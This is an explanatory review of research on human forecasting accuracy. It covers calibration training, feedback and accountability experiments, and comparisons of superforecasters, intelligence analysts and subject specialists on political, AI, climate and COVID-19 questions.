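People can forecast badly because their estimates are consistently too high or too low, because they know too little, or because their estimates vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these sources of error and used it to work out how training and teamwork had affected each one.

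They illustrate the idea with the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. Someone who knows neither result should say 25%, for an expected score of 0.19 on the 0 to 1 scale. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this information improves the expected score to 0.125. A biased forecaster, who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, will say 36% and score 0.20. A noisy forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first one. This forecaster also says 0% or 50%, but the estimates are unrelated to the outcome, so the expected score is 0.25.

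The model applies the same idea to political events. It assumes that every event depends on the sum of many positive and negative signals, and happens if that sum, Z\*, is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of the sum, Z. The three quantities are then

bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*.

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The model scales Z\* so that information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything relevant. Identifying which kind of error a person made requires many forecasts on many events, and assumes that forecasters don't already know about and correct for their own bias and noise.

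Satopää and colleagues analysed forecasts made 30 days before the outcome on yes-or-no questions that had been open for no more than 180 days. They reframed the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time. Bias therefore means expecting too much or too little change. The last three columns below give each source's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score.

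| Comparison | Brier score (0 to 1) | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Joining a team, untrained people | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Joining a team, trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against ordinary trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

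Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Among people working alone, noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70, while information stayed at 0.34 and bias barely changed. Teamwork also reduced noise, gave people more information, and made them less inclined to overestimate change. Superforecasters did better on noise, information and bias, though that comparison was not randomized.

The definition of bias partly explains why a course on avoiding biases left bias almost unchanged. Psychologists usually call overconfidence a bias, but in this model it counts as noise, because overconfident estimates stray too far from the base rate in both directions. If trained people stopped saying 95% when they meant 80%, the change would appear in the table as less noise. The result therefore fits the finding by Mellers and colleagues that training reduced overconfidence.

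The percentages are also rough, despite their decimal places. Trained people in teams had scores about a quarter lower than trained people working alone, but the three contributions add up to only 18%, so the model doesn't reproduce the whole improvement. Still, the model's main practical lesson is plausible: removing noise entirely would cut the comparison groups' error by about half, more than removing bias or supplying full information. Averaging several people's forecasts is an easy way to start reducing noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), by the same researchers, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

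### When the trained teams did worse

On the China Sea question, which a fatal stabbing settled in December 2011, trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where lower is better. These scores are equivalent to steady forecasts of a 15% and a 19% chance of a death. If nobody had died by the deadline, those forecasts would have scored 0.045 and 0.072. The trained teams in effect accepted a larger penalty in the unlikely case that someone died, in exchange for a slightly better score if nobody did.

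The worse score also doesn't mean that the teams had misjudged the risk. By a rough calculation, a forecaster who started at the 20% base rate and lowered the estimate at the right pace would have scored about 1.55, worse than either group. The untrained forecasters may have done better on this question partly because they hadn't lowered their estimates enough. Forecasters who stop overestimating change will usually score better, since most questions end with the status quo, but they will score worse on the few that don't.

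The two groups differed by 0.13 on one question. Averaged over the 85 questions that closed in the first season, that is about 0.0015 per question, while the trained teams led by 0.10 in the middle weeks.

### Who took part and who ran the tests

The participants were volunteers with degrees who were willing to spend months forecasting for little money. People whose employer sends them on a course may pay less attention to it, or may have more to learn. Participants also chose which questions to answer, and trained people and team members attempted fewer than others in the first year. Standardized scores adjust for how hard those questions were, but not for whether people chose subjects they knew well.

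The untrained groups took no substitute course, so some of the benefit may have come from feeling prepared or taking the task more seriously. The researchers who designed the training also competed in the tournament and reported the results. However, IARPA supplied the questions and the project later made its data public, which limited their ability to present their own program too favorably. Independent tests are still needed, and the two below examine similar training but not the same course.

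### Independent tests of similar training

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested nearly 2,000 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They were attending four defence colleges, where more than 90% of most classes took part. Each person gave probabilities for 30 to 40 statements, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The participants were badly overconfident. Statements they called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time.

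A random subset of participants first spent about two minutes reading an explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274 on the 0 to 1 scale, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it, an improvement of about 6%. That is similar to the gain from the Good Judgment course in its last two seasons. However, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either group.

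Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. Friedman's experiment can't show how much the effect helps with predictions or whether it lasts, because most of the statements were about present facts and each person took the survey only once. The Good Judgment course probably did more than lower people's confidence, since Mellers and colleagues found that it improved both calibration and discrimination over seasons of eight to ten months. Moving every estimate towards 50% by the same proportion can improve calibration but doesn't change discrimination.

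Lower confidence can also do harm. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course took three to four hours, included repeated quizzes with scores, and taught analysts to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. The analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities before and after the course.

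One task was to give a range that had a 90% chance of containing the right figure. The analysts' ranges were much too narrow at first, and the course made them considerably better calibrated. The other task was to judge whether statements were true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. The analysts were underconfident on this task before the course and more underconfident after it. People who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other, which suggests that the analysts had learned to be less sure of themselves in general rather than to judge when they were likely to be right.

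The study had no untrained group for comparison, and estimating city populations differs greatly from political forecasting. But Kelly and Mandel point to earlier research on more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident. Training designed to reduce overconfidence could make forecasts worse if analysts already hedge too much, so an organisation should score some of its analysts' past forecasts before training them.

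## What feedback does: laboratory studies and working professions

Scoring people's past forecasts helps others decide how far to trust them, and it may also improve their next forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's experiments on training and teamwork can't show how much scoring helps, because everyone in them received scores. Mellers and colleagues' leader boards showed each forecaster's Brier score and those of the top 10% in the same condition. In laboratory experiments that varied feedback, people who saw a summary of their past overconfidence usually became better calibrated, often after a round or two. Their discrimination rarely improved, because that seems to require learning more about the subject.

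### Why outcomes alone are hard to learn from

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is the answer to a particular question. Performance feedback is a summary of someone's accuracy over many questions, such as a graph showing that events a person called 90% likely happened only 70% of the time. Environmental feedback is information about the subject itself, such as the fact that pneumonia is associated with a high fever.

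It is hard to learn from outcomes one at a time. Suppose a forecaster says 80% ten times and is right six times. She may just have been unlucky, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about 12% of the time. If she is right only 30 times out of 50, bad luck is a very poor explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in a thousand tries. Few people can remember 50 forecasts and their outcomes accurately enough to notice the pattern, but a written summary would show it.

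### Calibration training in the laboratory

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each session, the researchers spent five to ten minutes going over each person's calibration graph, Brier score and overconfidence measure with them. People became better calibrated, but nearly all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A three-session version produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

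People may have learned so quickly because, as Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest, they only adjusted the size of the probabilities they reported. In Foster and Hart's terms, they would have labelled their bins more accurately without sorting the questions any better. This fits the other main result, that discrimination did not improve.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback on forecasts of football games. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Before each of the last three sessions, some groups received simple outcome feedback, while others received performance feedback on their calibration, discrimination or another statistical breakdown of their scores.

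Only the feedback on calibration clearly worked. It made people better calibrated and less inclined to give probabilities that were too high, and the improvement came all at once, between the second and third sessions. Simple outcome feedback had very little effect. Feedback on discrimination did hardly any better, understandably, since a forecaster who learns that she is bad at telling winners from losers still doesn't know which team will win. People who received performance feedback also began to use rounder numbers, such as 0.7 instead of 0.73, so part of what they learned was how to use the probability scale.

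Other experiments had more mixed results. In a study of stock-price forecasts, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that even simple outcome feedback improved calibration, but forecasters' skill improved only when they received performance feedback or saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts. Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five clues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they rarely did, and they performed worse than the equation. In two experiments, neither outcome feedback nor ordinary calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback did, and it also made people rely more on the equation.

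Kelly and Mandel review this literature and find that performance feedback has helped in many tasks, with some exceptions. Outcome feedback has had more mixed results, improving calibration in some studies and turning overconfidence into underconfidence in others. Du and colleagues found in 2012 that adding performance feedback to outcome feedback brought no further benefit. Performance feedback is probably the better choice for overconfident people, but its effect depends on the task and how the trainer presents it.

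### What a lesson in art history did

Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with knowledge of the subject in one experiment. They showed 84 students, none of whom had studied art history, slides of artworks from four periods, including the Renaissance and Impressionism. For each slide, students saw two possible periods and gave the probability that the work came from the later one. They judged 100 slides before training and another 100 afterwards, half of them hard and half easy.

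The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Students in one group received a calibration graph of their first 100 answers and a few minutes of personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities where they weren't justified. The second group had a 30-minute lecture on the four periods, took notes and practised on 20 slides. The third group did an unrelated task. The table gives each group's results before and after training. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence.

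| Slides and training | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Discrimination | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 19 to 11 | 0.048 to 0.039 | 0.293 to 0.259 |
| Hard, art history lesson | 18 to 18 | 0.054 to 0.092 | 0.287 to 0.233 |
| Hard, no training | 19 to 17 | 0.055 to 0.056 | 0.286 to 0.273 |
| Easy, performance feedback | 4 to −2 | 0.106 to 0.116 | 0.187 to 0.176 |
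| Easy, art history lesson | 4 to 11 | 0.109 to 0.141 | 0.177 to 0.152 |
| Easy, no training | 5 to 2 | 0.112 to 0.135 | 0.175 to 0.153 |

Performance feedback made students less overconfident on the hard slides but no better at telling the periods apart. The lesson raised correct answers on those slides from 57% to 71%, but average confidence also rose, from about 75% to 90%, so the students remained about as overconfident as before. The lesson made them more overconfident on the easy slides, where they were afterwards about 92% confident on average and right 81% of the time.

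The benefits were clearest on the hard slides, but even there only the lesson improved Brier scores significantly more than no training. On the easy slides, untrained students improved about as much as those who had the lesson. Practice may have helped them, or the second set of slides may have been a little easier.

The experiment shows how knowledge can raise confidence faster than accuracy, which is how Collins interprets the record of Tetlock's experts, though half an hour on unfamiliar art is very different from a career studying Russian politics. It also suggests that a specialist who already discriminates well may gain from a calibration graph, while a well-calibrated amateur would do better to read about the subject.

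Using both hard and easy slides guarded against a false result. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and well calibrated or underconfident on easy ones, so anything that makes questions easier can appear to improve calibration. Stone and Opel describe a 1977 experiment in which people learned to tell European from American handwriting. Trained participants got 71% right, compared with 51% for untrained ones, and were better calibrated. The 1977 researchers attributed the better calibration to the task having become easier.

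### Feedback on real forecasts

Most of these experiments tested knowledge or judgments in a laboratory, and few have followed forecasters over months. One exception is *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, which followed 153 business students as they made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging of the app's training exercises took less than 30 minutes. In an analysis that matched similar students, this training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The researchers call the study exploratory, and football games resemble one another far more than political events do.

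People can also learn from others' mistakes, as the officers and officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* did when they read about earlier participants' overconfidence. A summary of their own results might have helped them more, but Friedman didn't test this.

### Professions with good and bad feedback

Kelly and Mandel name meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as the usual exceptions to the rule that people judge probabilities poorly. All three groups are very well calibrated and receive timely feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain knows by the next day whether it rained. Bridge players bid to win a certain number of tricks and find out within minutes whether they did, and bettors know the result as soon as the race ends.

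Meteorologists have long studied their own probability forecasts. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments in four US National Weather Service forecast offices. In one, forecasters gave temperature ranges and the probability that the true temperature would fall inside them. In the 1980s Murphy and his colleagues found that feedback on calibration helped working weather forecasters, so prompt feedback probably explains at least part of their good calibration.

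These groups have more in common than feedback. They judge the same kind of event repeatedly, and people who are bad at cards or betting may give up. Racetrack odds also combine many people's bets, so individual errors partly cancel. The comparison between professions is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of feedback than the experiments are, but it shows that people can be well calibrated about uncertain events.

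Doctors usually get worse feedback. Kelly and Mandel cite research showing that clinicians are overconfident in their diagnoses and oncologists in their predictions of clinical trial results. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of having pneumonia and prescribes an antibiotic. If the patient gets better, the doctor may have been right, or the patient may have had a virus that would have cleared up anyway. If the patient doesn't come back, the doctor may never find out what happened.

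National security officials often get no feedback on their probability estimates. Every group that took Friedman's survey told him that such feedback was new to them. The table compares the officials' calibration with that of two other groups.

| Stated probability | True for officials | True for online survey workers | True for Good Judgment Project forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
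| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials' work involves judging uncertain situations abroad, but they were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited through an online marketplace. The officials were even more overconfident on the survey's few questions about the future than on the rest. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who saw their scores regularly, were much better calibrated. Feedback may explain some of that difference, but the volunteers also answered different questions and could look things up and revise their answers.

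Poor feedback doesn't always lead to overconfidence. The Canadian intelligence forecasts discussed earlier were underconfident, and Kelly and Mandel cite related work in which analysts were most underconfident where they were probably under the most pressure to answer for their judgments. Without regular scores, people may become more certain or more cautious, depending on which their job rewards.

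### When to trust an expert's intuition

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs precede the same outcomes, and the expert must have had prompt feedback to learn those signs. Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Roulette gives instant feedback, but practice doesn't help because there is no pattern to learn.

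Political forecasting meets the first condition only partly. Some forecasters are consistently better than others, which would be impossible if political events had no pattern. But the patterns vary by subject. Tetlock's specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than other people but had no advantage on borders and secession. Forecasters also have many past cases of leaders losing office to learn from, and far fewer of a nuclear-armed state breaking up.

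In ordinary working life, political experts barely meet the second condition. Elections come years apart, governments keep their reasons secret, and experts can still disagree long afterward about whether a policy worked. Even a clear result may not show whether a judgment was good. Friedman points out that a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses may have judged badly or may have been unlucky.

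Forecasting tournaments improve feedback by using short deadlines and fixed rules, but they can't make politics more regular. Scores don't guarantee learning either, since the untrained volunteers who returned for another season were no more accurate than newcomers. Political experts' intuition therefore deserves little trust unless they can point to a track record or explain their estimate using similar past cases. Their confidence is a poor substitute for either, because the officials in Friedman's study were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they claimed complete certainty.

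Even when both conditions hold, a person isn't necessarily the best source of a forecast. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) quotes Kahneman and Klein's observation that in highly predictable settings people sometimes fail through lapses of attention. Algorithms don't have such lapses, so they tend to do better there.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

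The tournament's fourth season came closer to a direct test of feedback. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers, all trained by the project, to be accountable for outcomes, for reasoning or for both. Those accountable for outcomes received a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those accountable for reasoning received a monthly score out of 100 for how they had worked. Everyone learned how the questions turned out, but people in the reasoning group got a breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season ended.

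Half of the reasoning score came from other forecasters, who rated people's written explanations for usefulness and for how well they applied the training. The other half came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and reading news stories on the site.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on the 0 to 2 scale. The outcome group scored 0.277, the group accountable for both scored 0.297, and the reasoning group scored 0.330. Individual forecasters' scores differed much less between groups. People in the reasoning group scored 0.018 worse than those in the outcome group, and people accountable for both did as well as those accountable for outcomes alone. The outcome and reasoning groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, which suggests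 that people learned something from their scores during the season.

This result contradicted many earlier studies, in which people held accountable for results stuck with failing plans or thought less carefully. Most of those experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers, so participants had little chance to learn. But *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally didn't help on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made performance worse. The benefit may depend on questions that are hard but partly predictable, with clear answers arriving every few weeks.

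The test may also have been unfair to the system that rewarded reasoning. Counting links and news clicks is a crude way to measure how well someone thinks, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system. In all three groups, people who reported using the training advice more often were more accurate, so the advice seems to have been sound. But rewarding people for following it worked less well than rewarding them for being right.

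The reasoning group did write more persuasive explanations. When forecasters outside the experiment read them, they changed their own estimates 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's explanations. About 85% of the changes were improvements, whichever group had written the explanation. But having to justify themselves did not make the reasoning group more accurate, so a persuasive explanation is not a reliable sign of an accurate forecaster.

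Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters accountable for outcomes with a group that received neither scores nor feedback on their reasoning. The averaged forecasts scored 0.282 with accountability and 0.411 without it, a very large difference by the tournament's standards. Unfortunately, the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers assigned people to these two groups at random. The group without feedback had no training either, though this probably matters less. In the main experiment, the averaged forecasts of trained and untrained people accountable for outcomes scored almost the same, at 0.277 and 0.269. (Training mainly reduces noise, and so does averaging, which may explain why it added nothing here.)

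Even a properly randomized version of this comparison would not show why scores help. People may learn from their scores, or they may try harder because they know they are being scored.

### Why commentators learn little from their record

Most claims by newspaper columnists and television analysts are too vague to score, which is an extreme form of the second of Kahneman and Klein's problems. Ideally, commentators would attach a probability to each claim, but words can work if they use them consistently. Friedman asked some officials to choose from a fixed list of phrases and found that statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. A columnist could likewise count how many of the claims she called "almost certain" in the past year turned out to be false.

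A commentator can judge her own record only on claims with a date. She will notice when an undated claim comes true, but she can always treat one that hasn't as a prediction that may still come true. When she looks back at her work, she will therefore find more hits than misses even if she has no skill.

Hindsight bias makes this worse. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was and to misremember their own forecasts as closer to the outcome, as many of Tetlock's experts did. Kelly and Mandel cite research suggesting that outcome feedback can increase overconfidence in this way. For example, a hypothetical commentator privately gives ten events a 60% chance each, and six of them happen. Her Brier score is 0.24 on the 0 to 1 scale, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. A year later, she remembers having been 80% sure of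 the six that happened and only 40% sure of the four that didn't. The forecasts she remembers would have scored 0.088, so she thinks she forecasts much better than she does.

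## Subject specialists compared with proven forecasters

Specialists know far more about their field than most proven forecasters do, but few of them have ever received regular scores on their predictions. When researchers have compared the two groups directly, they have usually been similarly accurate, and the way their forecasts were combined has often mattered more than who made them. Many people believe that proven forecasters do better on the same questions and say that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%, but the study behind that figure did not compare superforecasters with analysts.

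### Where the 30% figure comes from

The figure became public on 1 November 2013, when David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in IARPA's project had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to secret data. He cited a participant in the project. The usual source for the claim today is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues. Ignatius can't have seen that paper's final results, because fewer than 20% of its questions had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, writing as executives of Good Judgment in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*.

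Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a site on the US government's classified network where analysts traded on world events. If a contract that pays one point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon trades at 0.60, the price implies a chance of about 60%. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the site before its funding ran out in 2020. The comparison covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. (Both scores are probably on the tournament's 0 to 2 scale, but the percentage would be the same on either scale.)

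Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, object that Good Judgment and the analysts' market differed in how they combined forecasts as well as in who made them. Good Judgment's algorithm took the latest probabilities from selected forecasters and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better test results. It then pushed the combined estimate towards 0% or 100%, because each person usually knows only part of the evidence, which tends to make the average too cautious. For example, if the weighted average is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or 84%. The analysts' market had no such adjustment.

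The method of combining the volunteers' forecasts determined whether they beat the analysts. Good Judgment's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* provides more evidence that the method matters. It describes an experiment in which people trading on prediction markets had to state a probability with each trade. When the researchers used tested algorithms to combine these probabilities, the results were at least as accurate as the market prices, even though the people and questions were the same. Some of the 34.7% is therefore probably due to the algorithm, but nobody has applied it to a crowd of intelligence analysts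 to find out how much.

Leech and Yagudin note that the scoring may have given Good Judgment's volunteers a further small advantage. Suppose a question closes as soon as an event happens and otherwise stays open for 100 days. When scores are averaged across days, a first-day forecast determines the whole score if the event happens that day, but only a hundredth of it if the event never happens. People can therefore score better by stating a higher probability than they believe. The volunteers who gave probabilities were scored this way and could have learned to exploit it, while people in both markets traded under a different rule.

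### Superforecasters, analysts and specialists

The winning crowd combined a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers. Leech and Yagudin first described the result as a win for superforecasters, as some of the Good Judgment Project's researchers had done in print. They changed the wording after a reader objected, and Good Judgment confirmed a few days later that the study had no superforecaster-only group. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that Good Judgment's website had added to the confusion.

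They do argue indirectly that a market made up only of superforecasters might also have beaten the analysts, because in the following year such a market was about as accurate as the winning algorithm. That is plausible, but the argument combines comparisons from two different years, and the analysts were still using a weaker method. Tetlock's own version of the claim, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, is more careful. He says the project beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market. This fits the finding that the two markets were about equally good.

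It isn't clear how many of the analysts were forecasting as specialists either. Analysts usually cover one region or topic, but the market had questions on everything, and they could choose which to answer. Christian Ruhl, replying to Leech and Yagudin, points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. He also mentions research showing that people give secret information too much weight because it is secret, which could cancel out some of its value. The study shows that a crowd of outsiders can beat a market of insiders when their forecasts are combined well, but it provides little evidence about whether knowing a subject helps.

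The accuracy of analysts' forecasts also varied with how their employers collected them. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that the analysts' prediction market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The reports seldom gave numbers, so readers had to estimate the probabilities the writers meant. The psychologist David Mandel objected that the readers who were better forecasters also produced more accurate "report" forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98 across five readers. The reports' scores may therefore partly measure the readers' forecasting skill. Even so, reading the reports did not make readers' own forecasts more accurate on average.

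### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Alan Barnes found a much better record in Canada. The forecasts they scored in 2014 came from real intelligence reports and were well calibrated, though underconfident. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a Mandel and Barnes analysis of more than 3,500 such forecasts that also found systematic underconfidence.

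Underconfidence of this kind worsens a Brier score by a fairly small amount. An analyst who says 75% about events that happen 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.11 on the 0 to 1 scale, compared with 0.09 if she had said 90%. The officials in Friedman's survey who said 80% about statements that were true 55% of the time would have averaged 0.31, compared with 0.25 if they had said 55%.

The Canadian record shows that specialists can give good probabilities in their ordinary work, where colleagues and superiors may hold them to account. It doesn't show whether proven forecasters would have done better, because no one else answered the same questions. The analysts also chose what to predict. A report on a stable country may include many safe forecasts, such as its government surviving the year, which improve both calibration and the overall score.

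### The 2022 tournament on existential risks

The most direct comparison is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Most of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

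Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's experts had also been less accurate than this kind of rule.

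The groups tied overall but made different mistakes. The table shows the average probability that each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
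| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, but specialists gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. Superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and specialists 600,000.

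In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. AI specialists may have understood something about their field that outsiders missed, or people who work on a technology may simply tend to be optimistic about it. Four correlated AI questions are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. The superforecasters' habit of staying close to the status quo had worked well in political tournaments, where most questions end without much change, but it worked poorly for AI, which was improving quickly.

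The tournament's design could have made the two groups' forecasts more similar than they would have been if the groups had never spoken. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters could therefore learn from specialists, who could pick up forecasting habits in return.

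The Institute now also regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists and superforecasters. In June 2026, specialists gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at the level the survey illustrates with electricity, and superforecasters gave 34%, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Among those who had also answered the first survey, superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as specialists. The two groups now largely agree, but the outcome is 14 years away, and their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

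### Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic

Specialists did clearly better than laypeople in a British survey from April 2020, early in the pandemic. Recchia and colleagues asked 140 epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public, to predict four figures for the end of the year. The table gives each group's median answer. "Numerate laypeople" are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

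| Figure at the end of 2020 | Outcome | Specialists | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

(The infection and fatality figures are themselves estimates, based on work by Imperial College London.)

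The specialists' advantage was smallest on the number of deaths, which depended on how the epidemic and the government's response would develop. It was much larger on the fatality rates. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many specialists had seen early estimates of these rates, while laypeople hadn't. Knowing where to find good estimates is a form of expertise, but a volunteer could have found the same ones in an afternoon.

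For each of the four figures, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. A well-calibrated person would expect to be right on three of the four. Specialists averaged 1.8, numerate laypeople 0.7 and all laypeople 0.5. Even the specialists were much too confident, though the survey may have made this worse by first asking for a single best guess, which tends to keep people's ranges close to that guess. The researchers recruited the specialists through social media, so these specialists may not resemble the people who advise governments.

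None of the laypeople had been selected for forecasting skill, so the survey can't show how specialists compare with proven forecasters. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) provides some evidence, from repeated surveys of disease modellers in the United States between February and May 2020. In one March survey, 18 modellers estimated how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March, less than two weeks later. The true number, 139,061, was higher than 15 of them had thought possible.

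By early May, both the modellers and forecasters on Metaculus were predicting US COVID-19 deaths for the whole of 2020. The modellers' median was 256,000 and the Metaculus median was 197,000. Both were far below the final count of 379,705, but the modellers were closer. Both groups' 80% ranges contained the final count, but the Metaculus range of 120,000 to 460,000 was much narrower, and so more useful, than the modellers' range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. Recchia and colleagues report these figures and mention other COVID-19 questions on which Metaculus forecasters appear to have beaten disease modellers.

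Expertise made little difference in two studies that compared people's COVID-19 forecasts with those of statistical models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises the studies, one covering Germany and Poland and the other the United Kingdom. People were better than the models at predicting cases over the next few weeks, but worse than a combination of models at predicting deaths. Both results held when the researchers counted only self-described experts. Models may have done well on deaths because deaths follow infections after a fairly regular delay. Case numbers also depend on holidays, testing and new rules, which people can take into account.

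### Political scientists on American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about the health of US democracy, has a longer record. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* scored the scholars' predictions of 69 bad events, such as deadly violence over an election result. An average of 254 scholars forecast each event. They gave the events a 45% chance on average, and 22% happened. When an individual scholar gave an event more than a 90% chance, it happened only 61% of the time.

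The average individual forecast scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and always saying 22%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.17. Nobody could have known the exact share in advance, but a forecaster who assumed that most alarming events don't happen would have beaten the typical political scientist.

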